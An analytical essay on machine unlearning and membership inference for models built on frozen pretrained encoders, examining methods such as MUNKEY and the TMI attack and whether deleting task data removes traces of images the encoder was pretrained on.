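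Raising the error on x could still disturb some of what the encoder learned from it earlier, but lower accuracy is poor evidence of removal. Tang and colleagues found that random relabelling and SalUn reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes but left their features easy to separate from those of other classes. The most useful changes were in the last layers. Skipping most of the earlier layers in Unmerge left forgetting just as effective and preserved more accuracy on everything else. This gives developers a reason to edit even less of the encoder.

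### Assuming that some data will never be deleted

Many of these methods assume that nobody will ask to delete the "core" data, such as ImageNet, and Golatkar and colleagues state this openly. In their mixed-privacy setting, people may withdraw only user data, and they define the forget set to share no images with the core data. Ordinary training produces the core weights, and the user data affect only the linear weights u described earlier.

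Leaving the encoder alone makes forgetting much faster. Golatkar and colleagues removed 10% of the user data over ten requests. Each request took two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining, so forgetting was 16 to 25 times faster. The resulting model behaved much like the retrained one, including in how quickly it relearned the forgotten images.

In one experiment, Golatkar and colleagues deliberately make the core and user data overlap. They add 30% of a dataset of aircraft photographs to the core data and use the whole dataset, including that 30%, as the user data. Compared with using only ImageNet as the core, this improved accuracy and left less information about the forget set in the user weights. They assume that nobody will ask to forget any of the 30%. If somebody did ask to forget one of those photographs, the method could remove it from the user weights,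 but it would remain in the core weights, which the measure of remaining information does not include. A developer could therefore get better forgetting scores by moving task images into the pretraining data.

*Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) still uses this design. It trains its core weights on a public dataset and assumes that deletion requests will cover only the user data.

### The dispute over public pretraining data

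The core-data assumption is safest when the pretraining data is public in a sense that gives nobody reason to object. Differential privacy researchers have argued about this because they often use the same two-stage design. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the usual approach as pretraining on public data without privacy protection, then fine-tuning privately on the sensitive dataset.

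Pretraining gives a large gain in accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues cite a model trained privately on ImageNet alone that labelled 39.4% of images correctly at ε = 8. Another model, pretrained on 4 billion web images, reached 86.8% at the much stricter ε = 1.

Tramèr and colleagues object that publicly accessible data can still be sensitive. People who post a photograph or phone number for one purpose haven't agreed to others, and some material goes online by mistake or without the knowledge of the person it concerns. Their main example is Peter W., a real person whose phone number the language model GPT-2 can reproduce because he once included it in a technical report to the government. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with very strict differential privacy and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. If the model prints Peter W.'s number, the company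 can truthfully reply that its guarantee covered only the messages. Pretraining data gets "absolutely no privacy", and they think most people would find the company's label misleading.

The clinic's app outputs a label for a wound, so it couldn't reproduce a photograph in this way. Any harm would have to take another form, such as revealing that a picture was in P. But the word "forgotten" is still a problem, because a patient who reads that the app has "forgotten" a photograph is unlikely to think of the encoder as an exception.

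Tramèr and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the harm came from putting the number online, not from training on it. They reply that a model can spread information far beyond its original context, just as publishing someone's scattered personal details in one place does harm even if each detail was already available. The second is that companies only need to explain the guarantee better. They reply that people already find differential privacy hard to understand, and that dividing data into two tiers makes it harder, especially when people can't tell which tier their data is in.

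The most useful pretraining data may also be the least safe to treat as public. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) observes that as the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets become more alike, expected accuracy improves, but the assumption that the pretraining data is public becomes more doubtful. Golatkar and colleagues' aircraft experiment fits this pattern.

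The trade-off may not be severe, though. Rost and colleagues did not adapt DINOv3 to underwater images, yet their head scored 91.5% on a measure that weights each category equally, compared with 88.9% for the best published network fine-tuned for the task. The web images used to pretrain DINOv3 may well include some fish, but developers evidently don't need to pretrain on images from their own dataset.

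*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025), by contrast, gives the example of a small hospital that wants to fine-tune a public image network to find lung cancer in X-rays. The hospital can't afford to train its own network, and the public one probably had no privacy protection, but protecting the hospital's X-rays may still be essential. If those X-rays have never left the hospital, they cannot be in P, so a guarantee for the second stage protects them in full. Refusing that guarantee because the encoder has none would leave the hospital's patients worse off without helping anyone whose pictures are in P.

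This reply depends on knowing that an image is only in the task data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) treats this as a condition of the guarantee and meets it by fine-tuning GPT-J, a language model, on Wikipedia articles created after 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's pretraining data. The clinic could often confirm this for its own images by comparing dates, since a photograph taken after the company released φ can't have been in P.

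The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the second-stage guarantee is mathematically precise, and they credit this line of research with showing that private training can work on complex problems. They object to calling the whole model private. For unlearning, the clinic could answer much of this objection by telling patients which encoder it uses and that deletion covers only the part of the app it trained itself. A patient with a new photograph would then know that the deletion was complete, while Lapine, whose pictures were already in LAION-5B, would know to ask whether the encoder had learned from them.

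## What did unlearning achieve when the encoder had already seen every image?

An experiment by Laguna and colleagues shows that a successful deletion can mean little for somebody in Lapine's position. They deleted 10,000 images from a system whose frozen encoder had already trained on all of them. Afterwards the system behaved almost exactly like one retrained without those images, and an attack could hardly distinguish them from images the system had never stored. But the deletion did not change the encoder, which kept whatever it had learned from the deleted images.

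### How the system stores and deletes an image

MUNKEY, short for "machine unlearning via key deletion", contains two networks, a frozen encoder and a classifier. The encoder, already trained on ImageNet pictures and their labels, is used only to find similar images. Laguna and colleagues call an image's features its key. The classifier, which learns the task from scratch, is a small vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Extra input is easy to add as another item in that sequence.

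Each training image's extra item is a token, here a list of 128 numbers that training adjusts along with the classifier's weights. The memory stores each image's token next to its key. Ideally, the details peculiar to one image end up in its token, where a developer can delete them, while the classifier's weights capture only what many images share.

Nothing guarantees this division, so Laguna and colleagues designed the training to encourage it. In the Tiny ImageNet experiment, the classifier gets the token without the image a tenth of the time, and the image without the token another tenth, so that it can't rely entirely on either. A fifth of the time, training also replaces an image's own token with a weighted average of the tokens of 2 to 16 similar images, because the classifier has to work this way with new images, which have no token of their own. The similar images' tokens stay fixed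 during such a step, so they don't absorb details of the image being classified.

To label a new image, MUNKEY computes its key and finds the four stored keys closest to it by angle. It then runs the classifier four times, each time on the new image together with one of the four tokens, and takes a weighted average of the outputs. A neighbour whose key has similarity s to the new key gets a weight proportional to

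e^(s / 0.07).

The small divisor makes the closest neighbour count for much more than the others. Suppose someone shows the system an image already in its memory. The image's own key has a similarity of 1. If the next three keys each have a similarity of 0.8 (an invented figure), the image's own token gets about 85% of the weight.

Unlearning an image means deleting its key and its token. When someone shows the system that image again, it uses four other neighbours. Deletion takes practically no time, whereas NegGrad+ took almost 13 minutes to unlearn a tenth of CIFAR-10 from an ordinary transformer. But the unlearning isn't exact, because the classifier's weights were also trained on the deleted image and deletion doesn't change them. Laguna and colleagues therefore have to test how much of the image's influence remains.

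### The Tiny ImageNet result

The evaluation compares each unlearned system with a retrained reference on four percentages: accuracy on new images, accuracy on the retain set, accuracy on the forget set, and the AUC of a membership inference attack, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. The "average gap" is the mean of the four absolute differences. MUNKEY's reference is another MUNKEY with the same frozen encoder, trained only on the retain set. For methods such as NegGrad+, which edit an ordinary network, the reference is an ordinary small transformer trained from scratch on the retain set.

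Galilai Group's dataset guide, *Tiny ImageNet*, gives the image size as 64 by 64 pixels. Laguna and colleagues enlarged the 100,000 training images to fit their networks and randomly chose a tenth of them as the forget set.

| | New images | Retain set | Forget set | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUNKEY after deletion | 70.86 | 99.94 | 71.73 | 51.19 |
| MUNKEY retrained, same encoder | 70.63 | 99.94 | 70.62 | 50.10 |
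| Nearest-neighbour search, same encoder | 66.56 | 77.46 | 66.78 | 49.99 |
| Plain transformer retrained from scratch | 36.74 | 76.78 | 36.30 | 49.87 |
| Plain transformer after NegGrad+ | 34.73 | 86.54 | 49.34 | 62.31 |

MUNKEY differs from its reference by 0.23, 0, 1.11 and 1.09 points, so its average gap is

(0.23 + 0 + 1.11 + 1.09) / 4 ≈ 0.61.

The next best method was NegGrad+, with a gap of 9.31. For the task data, deleting entries had almost the same effect as retraining the system without them, at least on these four measures.

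The table also shows that much of the system's accuracy comes from its encoder. Nearest-neighbour search trains no classifier and only looks up the closest keys and counts their labels. Yet it labelled 67% of new images correctly, compared with 37% for a transformer trained on the retain set alone. The encoder's general knowledge of photographs explains some of this difference, and its earlier training on these same photographs may also contribute, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

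### Why an AUC near 50 does not show that the encoder forgot

In nearest-neighbour search, deleting an image's key and label leaves the memory with the same entries it would have if nobody had ever added the image, so deletion is exact for the task data. The encoder had trained on all 10,000 deleted images and did not change, yet the attack's AUC was 49.99. An attack can therefore have an AUC of 50 even when every deleted image has pretraining membership.

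MUNKEY's score of 51.19 has the same limitation. Its retrained reference uses the same encoder, so the small gap between MUNKEY and the reference is evidence only about the classifier and the memory.

Why the attack found no trace of the encoder's earlier training depends partly on which images served as non-members. Laguna and colleagues used a random 60% of the 10,000 validation images in Tiny ImageNet. Those images also come from ImageNet, but it is unclear whether they come from the split used to train encoders or from ImageNet's own validation split.

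If the non-members come from the training split, the encoder had trained on them too, and the attack was comparing images in P with other images in P. Even if the encoder remembered its training data well, that would not have helped the attack tell the two groups apart, and the AUC would have been close to 50 anyway.

If they come from the validation split, few of them were in P. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) puts the strict overlap between ImageNet's validation and training images at 1.58%. In that case, the attack compared images that the encoder had trained on with images that it mostly hadn't, and found no difference. Nearest-neighbour search was also about equally accurate on both groups (66.78% and 66.56%). This would be mildly reassuring, because an outsider who sees only the system's answers would learn little about P from a simple attack, but it would not mean that the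 encoder had forgotten anything.

MUNKEY's design makes such traces hard to detect from its answers alone. The encoder affects an answer only by choosing four neighbours and setting their weights, so most of what it computes about an image never reaches the output. Someone with a copy of the encoder could examine the features directly, and attacks on pretraining data can use that access.

### When reference models cancel the encoder's contribution

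The Tiny ImageNet figures appear to come from a simple attack described in an appendix, because the same 51.19 appears there. The attack trains a logistic regression to distinguish training images from test images using four quantities computed from the system's output: the loss, the entropy (how spread out the probabilities are), the confidence, and the margin between the leading labels.

For their main experiments, on CIFAR-10 and the skin lesions, Laguna and colleagues use a more demanding attack with 64 shadow models. These are models that the attacker trains for comparison, also called reference models. They cite a method by Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, which starts from a ratio:

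r(x) = the target model's confidence in the correct label of x / the reference models' average confidence in it.

Dividing by the average is useful because some images are easy. Any reasonable model is confident about them, whether or not it trained on them, and the ratio removes this shared confidence. The attack then compares r(x) with the same ratio for many random images z from the general population. Its score is the share of those images for which

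r(x) / r(z) ≥ γ,

where γ is a threshold of at least 1. A high score means that the target model fits x unusually well, compared both with other models and with other images. Ideally, x would be in the training data of half the reference models. To save computing, Zarifzadeh and colleagues also offer a version that trains only models without x and estimates what the others would have done.

They specify that reference models should have the same structure as the target and training data from the same distribution. For a system built on a pretrained encoder, this leaves open whether the reference models should use the same encoder or each have their own. That choice determines whether the attack can detect pretraining membership.

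Suppose an image x was in P, and a system that has never trained on x in either round gives its correct label a confidence of 60%. Suppose the encoder's earlier training on x raises this to 75%, and that unlearning has removed x from the task part perfectly. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Reference models, none with x in the task data | Target's confidence | References' average | r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
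| All share the target's encoder | 75% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Each has its own encoder, pretrained without x | 75% | 60% | 1.25 |

With the shared encoder, the extra 15 points appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so x looks like an easy image and the attack detects nothing unusual. With separate encoders, the extra confidence does not cancel, and the attack can detect it.

Laguna and colleagues do not say whether their 64 models share the key encoder. Sharing it would be the obvious choice, since otherwise they would have to pretrain 64 encoders. It would also suit an attack on task membership, which should rule out every other reason a model might be confident about an image. But if the models do share the encoder, even a very powerful version of this attack would be designed to exclude the encoder's influence.

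### What the attack can detect

An AUC near 50 is meaningful only if the attack would have scored higher had information about the deleted images remained. Laguna and colleagues provide a check with a variant of MUNKEY that has no learned tokens and feeds keys directly into the classifier. Without tokens, the classifier's weights have to hold the details of particular images, and deleting entries doesn't change those weights.

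On Tiny ImageNet, this variant still labelled 99.99% of the forgotten images correctly, and the simple attack reached an AUC of 77.30. After retraining without the forget set, the figures were 68.34% and 49.93. Both versions have the same frozen encoder, so the 27-point difference in AUC must come from task training that remains in the classifier. The attack can therefore detect task membership that survives a deletion, which makes MUNKEY's AUC of 51.19 decent evidence that little of it survived there. The comparison doesn't show whether the attack can detect pretraining membership, because that was the same in both versions.

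On the skin lesions, the direct-key variant scored 61.76. A version of retrieval-augmented classification, in which deletion also does not change the trained classifier, scored 61.51.

The attack is much less sensitive on easy tasks. On PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of colorectal tissue, the direct-key variant labelled 98.99% of new images correctly. After deletion it labelled every forgotten image correctly, against 98.94% for its reference, which suggests that it retained information about some of them. Yet the attack's AUC was only 51.22, because when a classifier is nearly always right and confident, its outputs for training images differ little from its outputs for new ones. MUNKEY itself showed the same pattern on this dataset, with 99.95% of forgotten images correct, 98.78% for its reference and an AUC of 50.77. If the clinic's app were that accurate, an AUC near 50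 would be weak evidence of forgetting, even in the clinic's own part of the app.

Other results suggest that MUNKEY's unlearning of task data is good but incomplete. Its average gap on the skin lesions rose from 1.27 to 3.15 with shorter tokens of 64 numbers, and fell to 0.87 with tokens of 256. This fits the idea that the tokens store details if they have room for them. Making the classifier larger, however, worsened unlearning. When Laguna and colleagues replaced their 5.5-million-parameter transformer with one of 85.8 million, the AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.40 to 55.63, perhaps because the larger network could memorise more in its own weights.

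The test closest to a patient's request deletes a single image. Laguna and colleagues ran it 20 times on CIFAR-10, each time ranking the deleted image among 50 others of the same class by how much it looked like a training image. The deleted images averaged the 53.9th percentile, compared with 49.7 for the references and 50 expected by chance. With only 20 images, luck alone would typically move that average by six or seven points, so the test can't rule out a small leak.

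They also deleted all 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class, and did this for each of the ten classes in turn. Accuracy on the deleted images fell to 3.7%, compared with zero for the retrained reference. However, the encoder would still give pictures of a deleted class, such as horses, much the same features as before. If a developer added a few labelled horses to a nearest-neighbour memory built on that encoder, the system could recognise horses again without any further training.

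Laguna and colleagues also ran an attack with the memory disconnected, which tests the weights trained on T but not the encoder. MUNKEY uses its key encoder only to find entries in the memory, so disconnecting the memory removes the encoder from the computation. The attack targeted what they call the isolated image backbone, the small classifier that works from image patches alone. The attack's AUC was 51.03 on CIFAR-10 and 50.81 on the skin lesions, close to the references' 50.26 and 50.23. This is limited evidence even about the weights trained on T, because accuracy fell below 40% on both datasets, and Laguna and colleagues themselves call the experiment a stress test under unusual conditions.

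### An encoder trained on separate images

To test whether MUNKEY still works without any overlap, Laguna and colleagues trained a new, small encoder on only 20% of a dataset's training images. They trained MUNKEY on the other 80% and took the forget set from there, so the encoder had never seen the images they later deleted. For comparison, they also ran MUNKEY with the usual ImageNet encoder.

| | New images | Forget set | Attack AUC | Average gap |
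|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, encoder trained on the separate 20% | 76.42 | 79.11 | 51.88 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet encoder | 92.28 | 92.64 | 51.39 | 0.48 |
| Skin lesions, encoder trained on the separate 20% | 74.41 | 77.50 | 52.41 | 1.62 |
| Skin lesions, ImageNet encoder | 80.62 | 83.57 | 51.86 | 1.59 |

This appendix again uses the simple attack. The control shows that MUNKEY's unlearning doesn't depend on an encoder pretrained on the images. It also comes closer to testing full deletion than the Tiny ImageNet experiment does. The deleted images were never in P, so the fixed-encoder target is the same as full deletion, and the gaps of 1.23 and 1.62 measure the distance from both. Some influence of the task data seems to remain, because MUNKEY was about three points more accurate on the forgotten CIFAR-10 images than its reference.

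Most of the fall in accuracy from 92% to 76% probably came from using a weaker encoder, not from keeping the datasets apart. The new encoder was a much smaller network and had only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to learn from. It barely helped. A plain transformer with no encoder, trained from scratch on the same 80% minus the forget set, labelled 75.49% of new images correctly, less than a point below MUNKEY. On the skin lesions the plain transformer reached 73.80%, also less than a point below MUNKEY. A developer who pretrained a large encoder on plenty of other images could avoid the overlap and might lose far less accuracy.

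The control also can't show how overlap affects the attack. CIFAR-10 came from TinyImages and the skin lesions came from dermatology collections, so the ImageNet encoder had probably seen few of these images, if any. In each comparison, then, neither encoder had probably seen much of the forget set. Laguna and colleagues did not run the control on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset with known overlap. A more direct test would have compared two encoders of the same size on Tiny ImageNet, one pretrained with the forget set and one without it.

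Testing other encoders doesn't resolve this. MUNKEY's average gap on CIFAR-10 was 0.45 with keys from CLIP and 0.42 with keys from DINOv2, compared with 0.58 for the ImageNet encoder in the same comparison. But each system again shared its encoder with its reference, so the gaps could be equally small whatever data the encoders had trained on.

Laguna and colleagues describe their results as empirical evidence from black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and say they offer no formal guarantee of forgetting. They also list the design's reliance on a key encoder as a drawback. Even in the control, MUNKEY would have had no entry to delete if someone had withdrawn one of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images used to train the small encoder.

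## Can the finished model reveal which images the encoder was trained on?

A finished model can reveal pretraining membership to someone who never sees the encoder, at least when the encoder is small. Abascal and colleagues were the first to show this, three years before Laguna and colleagues looked for traces of the task data. Their attack, TMI ("transfer membership inference"), queries only the finished model. In the best case, it distinguished images in P from similar images outside it with an AUC of 0.914.

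The attacker tries to decide whether an image was in P by sending pictures to the finished model and reading its confidence in every task label, but can't see the encoder's weights or features. Abascal and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the developer trained the model and can get data from the same sources. This is a strong assumption, and the attack relies heavily on it.

### How an image affects answers about something else

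A membership attack usually checks whether a model is unusually confident in an image's correct label, but a model built for a new task may not have that label. For example, one of the Tiny ImageNet pictures in the experiment shows a dugong, a large sea mammal, and the finished models classify pictures into the Caltech 101 categories, which don't include dugongs. Models whose encoders had been trained on this picture were more confident than the others that it showed an elephant or a platypus, but their confidence in "scissors" was nearly the same.

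A linear head shows how this can happen. Suppose pretraining on the picture changes its features by Δ. The total for a label with weights w then changes by w · Δ, if we ignore any change in w. The change is large for labels that depend on the same features as "dugong" and close to zero for the others. The head doesn't need to have trained on the picture, so the picture doesn't need to be in T.

### The same effect in an average

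Abascal and colleagues work out the theory for a much simpler model, which only estimates an average. P holds n lists of d random numbers, scattered around a centre μ. T holds m lists, scattered around a different centre, μ + ν. The developer wants to know the centre of T, but T is small, so the developer also uses P and publishes

α·x̄ + (1 − α)·ȳ,

where x̄ is the average of P, ȳ is the average of T, and α is the weight on P.

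To test whether a list c was in P, the attacker subtracts the expected values from the published estimate and from c, multiplies the two differences number by number, and adds the products. If c was not in P, the differences are unrelated and the sum is zero on average. If c was in P, its own scatter is part of x̄, and the sum averages αd/n. In both cases the standard deviation is about

√(d(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m)),

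so the attack works well when αd/n is large by comparison.

The developer chooses α to make the estimate as accurate as possible, which gives

α = d / (m(‖ν‖² + d/n) + d),

where ‖ν‖ is the distance between the two centres. The more P resembles T, the more weight the developer should put on P, and the more the estimate reveals about P. With 12,000 numbers in each list and centres 5 apart, the best α is about 0.77 and the attack's AUC is 0.96. With centres 10 apart, the best α is about 0.51 and the AUC is 0.78.

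These figures fit a P of 1,000 lists and a T of 100. At the smaller distance, members would score 9.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7. At the larger distance, they would average 6.2, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so more would look like non-members. If P held a million lists, the same formulas would give an AUC barely above 0.50, because each list would contribute only a millionth of x̄. Neural networks don't simply average their training data, and they can memorise unusual examples, so the signal in a real encoder may not fade this fast. But the calculation is a reason to be cautious about extending results from small datasets to very large ones.

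### The experiment

Abascal and colleagues pretrained 129 networks for each of two datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using a random half of the images for each network. Each image was therefore in P for about half of the networks, and the members and non-members came from the same source. They then gave each network a new last layer and fitted it to a task. One network was the target, and the other 128 were the attacker's reference models. They repeated the attack with different targets, for 128 trials in all.

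To test an image, the attacker makes eight versions of it by cropping and mirroring, and runs all eight through each reference model. This gives 1,024 lists of confidences, half of them from models whose encoders had trained on the image. A small neural network learns to tell the two halves apart and then classifies the target's confidences. Each reference model has its own encoder, so the encoder's contribution remains in the comparison. It would have cancelled out if all the reference models had shared the target's encoder, as in the earlier example of an image that merely looks easy.

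Using the target's whole list of confidences helped TMI find more members. On one task, it found 5.7% of them, compared with 0.7% for a simpler attack that used only the target's most likely label. Both figures are at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning the attack mistakes one non-member in a thousand for a member.

| Pretraining data → task | Weights trained on the task | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 1% false positives |
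|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet → Caltech 101 | Last layer only | 20.7% | 41.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet → Caltech 101 | 34% of weights | 11.0% | 26.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet → Caltech 101 | 96% of weights | 7.7% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-100 → coarse CIFAR-100 | Last layer only | 5.7% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | Last layer only | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 90% of weights | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-100 → pet breeds | All | 0.5% | 2.6% |

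"Last layer only" means a frozen encoder with a linear head. The AUC of 0.914 is for the first row. When Abascal and colleagues attacked the pretrained Tiny ImageNet networks directly, they found 37.2% of members at the same 0.1% false-positive rate, so an attacker who sees only the task model finds a little over half as many. On Coarse CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kinds of pictures into 20 broad groups instead of 100 classes, TMI's AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.83 for the direct attack.

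Fine-tuning more of the encoder weakened the attack but did not stop it. This fits the theory, since further training on T gives P less weight. So freezing the encoder, which allows exact unlearning of the task data with little compute, leaves pretraining images more exposed than fine-tuning does.

The pet task was the least similar to its pretraining data, and TMI's AUC was only 0.55. The dissimilarity may not be the only reason, because Abascal and colleagues also had to fine-tune every weight, since CIFAR-100 features were of little use for recognising breeds. Tramèr and colleagues expect web data to represent many sensitive tasks poorly, such as medical ones, so the clinic's task may also be unlike most of its encoder's pretraining data. If it is, the clinic's app would probably reveal less about P than a model that sorts everyday objects.

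### Fine-tuning with differential privacy

Private fine-tuning made little difference to these results. Abascal and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the last layer with differential privacy, using an ε of 0.5 or 1 and a δ of one in 100,000. At ε = 0.5 and 0.1% false positives, TMI found 3.3% of members on coarse CIFAR-100, compared with 5.7% without privacy. On CIFAR-10, it found 2.1% with privacy and 2.0% without. They attribute the small overall drop in the attack's accuracy to the task models being less accurate. Using differential privacy in pretraining has a much larger effect. They cite earlier research in which a direct attack fell to an AUC of 0.5 when the target model was trained with differential privacy, even at a loose ε of 8.

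Language models show a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most private adaptation methods had a negligible effect on the leakage of memorised pretraining text. The exception was prefix tuning, which reduced the leakage and trains extra inputs instead of the model's own weights.

In the image tests so far, no picture was in both datasets. Abascal and colleagues then added about 1,000 pretraining images to the task data, which puts those images in the same position as a scar photograph that both a crawler and the clinic had collected. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can do against data it covers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack can find a share of members no larger than

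e^ε × 0.1% + δ.

| | Limit at 0.1% false positives | Found by TMI | Limit at 1% false positives | Found by TMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| ε = 1 | 0.27% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 12.6% |

At the stricter threshold, TMI found more than 15 times as many members as the guarantee would allow if it covered both rounds of training.

The theorem behind differential privacy is still correct, but it compares models fitted to T with and without the image, on the same encoder φ. TMI exploits the difference between an encoder trained on the image and one that was not, which the theorem does not limit because the pretraining had no privacy protection.

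By the theorem, leaving an image out of T at ε = 1 lowers the chance that the attack flags it by at most a factor of e, apart from the tiny δ. So if the developer had left one of these images out of T but kept the encoder, TMI would still have flagged it at least about 1.5% of the time (4.2% divided by 2.72). The calculation for ε = 0.5 also gives 1.5%. Most of the signal above the 0.27% limit must therefore come from pretraining.

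Overlap on this scale also occurs in text datasets that researchers treat as private. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for generating text with differential privacy, searched for private training samples in RedPajama, an open collection that resembles the pretraining data of Llama models, and found about half the samples from one dataset. Membership attacks also tended to work better on datasets with more overlap.

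### What follows for unlearning

Abascal and colleagues didn't test unlearning, so applying their results to an unlearning guarantee requires an inference. The inference is direct when the unlearning is exact and the encoder is frozen. Suppose an image is in both P and T, and the developer deletes it from the head exactly. The new head has the same distribution as one trained without the image, but the encoder was still trained on it. TMI's main experiments attacked models in this situation, with the tested images in P but not in T. The same attack should therefore work equally well on an exactly unlearned model of the same kind, detecting about 20.7% of such images on the Caltech 101 task and 5.7% on coarse CIFAR-100.

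Certified removal (a proof that the unlearned model is statistically close to the retrained reference) wouldn't prevent this either. With ε = 0.1 and a very small δ, the unlearned head must behave so much like a refitted one that the detection rate can't fall far. If TMI detects 20.7% of images when it attacks refitted heads, it must detect at least 18.7% when it attacks unlearned ones. A stricter certificate would require the two rates to be even closer.

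An attacker who used TMI successfully would learn that the company had trained on the photograph, but this would not mean that the clinic had failed to delete it from its own part of the app. The harm is often smaller than when an attack reveals membership in a set of wound pictures, which discloses a medical condition. Membership in a web collection may reveal only that a picture was online. But somebody like Lapine, whose pictures reached the web without her consent, might want to use such an attack herself to get evidence that a company had trained on them.

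The inference is weaker for approximate unlearning. A method that raises a fine-tuned model's error on the forget set also changes its confidences, which could make the trace of pretraining harder or easier to detect. Also, Abascal and colleagues tested randomly chosen images, but people who ask for deletion may have unusual images, and networks are more likely to memorise those.

### Evidence from language models

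Abascal and colleagues also tested TMI on text, using Transformer-XL, a language model with 283 million weights that other researchers had pretrained on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned the last third of its weights on 10,000 examples to sort short texts into 14 topics. Pretraining their own copies was too expensive, so they trained a single attack on the model's outputs for many passages from inside and outside the pretraining data. The attack had an AUC of 0.67 and found 3.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On a less similar task, sorting questions from Yahoo Answers, the AUC was 0.59. Because the encoder was public and already trained, this test is closer to the clinic's situation than the image experiments are.

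In *Inside the Black Box*, Xin, Li and colleagues (2024) reported much higher success against four widely used language encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa. Their attacker knows 30,000 passages from the pretraining data, collects other texts as non-members, and trains a small network to distinguish the two groups using the task model's answers. For classification models built on BERT, about 77% of the texts the attack flagged as members were members. The figure was about 87% for BERT models on two other kinds of task.

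The members came from Wikipedia and books, while the non-members came from elsewhere, such as film reviews. If a model responds differently to encyclopaedia articles and film reviews, the attack could exploit that difference even if the model had trained on neither. To address this, Xin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase pretraining passages and used the paraphrases as non-members. Accuracy for BERT fell to between 56% and 61% on the three classification datasets, where guessing would get 50%, but stayed at 83% for finding names in text and for answering questions.

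They argue that a difference in style probably doesn't explain the remaining success, because similarity measures rate the paraphrases closer to the originals than other Wikipedia text is. But an attack needs only one consistent difference. In the examples they print, several Wikipedia passages have lost their punctuation, while the paraphrases have it. Some paraphrases also change the facts, for example by saying that a star burns helium instead of hydrogen. Training the same attack on the texts alone, without any model, could show how much these differences matter. Until that is done, TMI's random halves are better evidence than these higher scores.

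In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of attacks that use newer texts as non-members, because such texts differ from the training data in ways other than membership. They avoided this problem by training more than 4,000 language models on random halves of larger collections. They attacked the models directly, without a task in between.

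### Larger encoders and weaker attackers

TMI's image encoders trained on at most 50,000 pictures and went through them 100 or 200 times. The small dataset and the repetition both make memorisation easier. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments on models with 10 million to a billion weights, no attack reached an AUC of 0.7 after a typical training run with one pass through the data. Repetition made membership easier to detect, and for one model the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. A picture with many copies in P might likewise be easier to detect than a picture with one.

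Hayes and colleagues also found that examples from early in training tended to be harder to detect than later ones. In a two-stage model, all of P comes before T, so its traces have more time to fade if the developer fine-tunes the encoder. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of research on language models, reports that attacks are much more effective on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data. A task model fitted without an image can't contain more information about that image's pretraining membership than the encoder does. So if the best possible direct attack on a large encoder fails, an attack through the clinic's app will fail too.

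Fine-tuning may hide pretraining data without removing it, so a weak signal in the finished model doesn't mean the information is gone. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on pairs of names and email addresses, then on unrelated text until many of the addresses became hard to elicit. A small amount of further training on the model's own guesses raised the share of addresses they could recover from 42% to 63%. The same procedure produced no gain on a matching model that had not been trained on the addresses. An attacker must be able to retrain the model, so this method doesn't threaten an app that only answers queries.

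Most attackers would also lack the resources for TMI. Pretraining 129 networks on the scale of the largest DINOv3 would take about 7.9 million H100 GPU-hours, and the attacker would need Instagram pictures like the ones Meta used. The attack on Transformer-XL avoided repeated pretraining, but it needed passages whose membership was already known. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires neither repeated pretraining nor data of known membership. It looks for unusual similarities among the features of several pictures of the same person. But it works only if the attacker can see the features, which the clinic's app doesn't reveal.

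Even an attack that matches TMI's best result could mislead someone who tests many pictures. Suppose a million web pictures include 1,000 that were in P. At the rates for Caltech 101, the attack would flag 207 of those and 999 of the others, so about one flagged picture in six would be a member. The attack is more useful to someone who already has reason to suspect that a particular picture was in P.

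No one appears to have published an attempt to repeat TMI on an encoder the size of CLIP or DINOv3. Some evidence suggests that pretraining images do affect large encoders. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* found that OpenCLIP was about 14 percentage points more accurate on test images that had exact or near copies in its pretraining data than on the rest, and about 13 points more accurate than on randomly chosen test images. But pictures with many copies on the web may simply be easier to recognise, so this comparison isn't a membership test.

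Recent research on frozen encoders mostly measures task membership instead. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) compares attacks on the fine-tuning data. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained 200 heads at a time on frozen encoders to label chest X-rays. One encoder, RAD-DINO, had already trained on images from CheXpert, one of their two datasets. Their attack on CheXpert had an AUC of 0.694 with a linear head on that encoder, and 0.907 with a larger head trained for 30 passes. All 200 heads shared the encoder, so these scores measure only what the heads learned from the task data. They would have needed versions of RAD-DINO trained without some of the images to test for pretraining membership.

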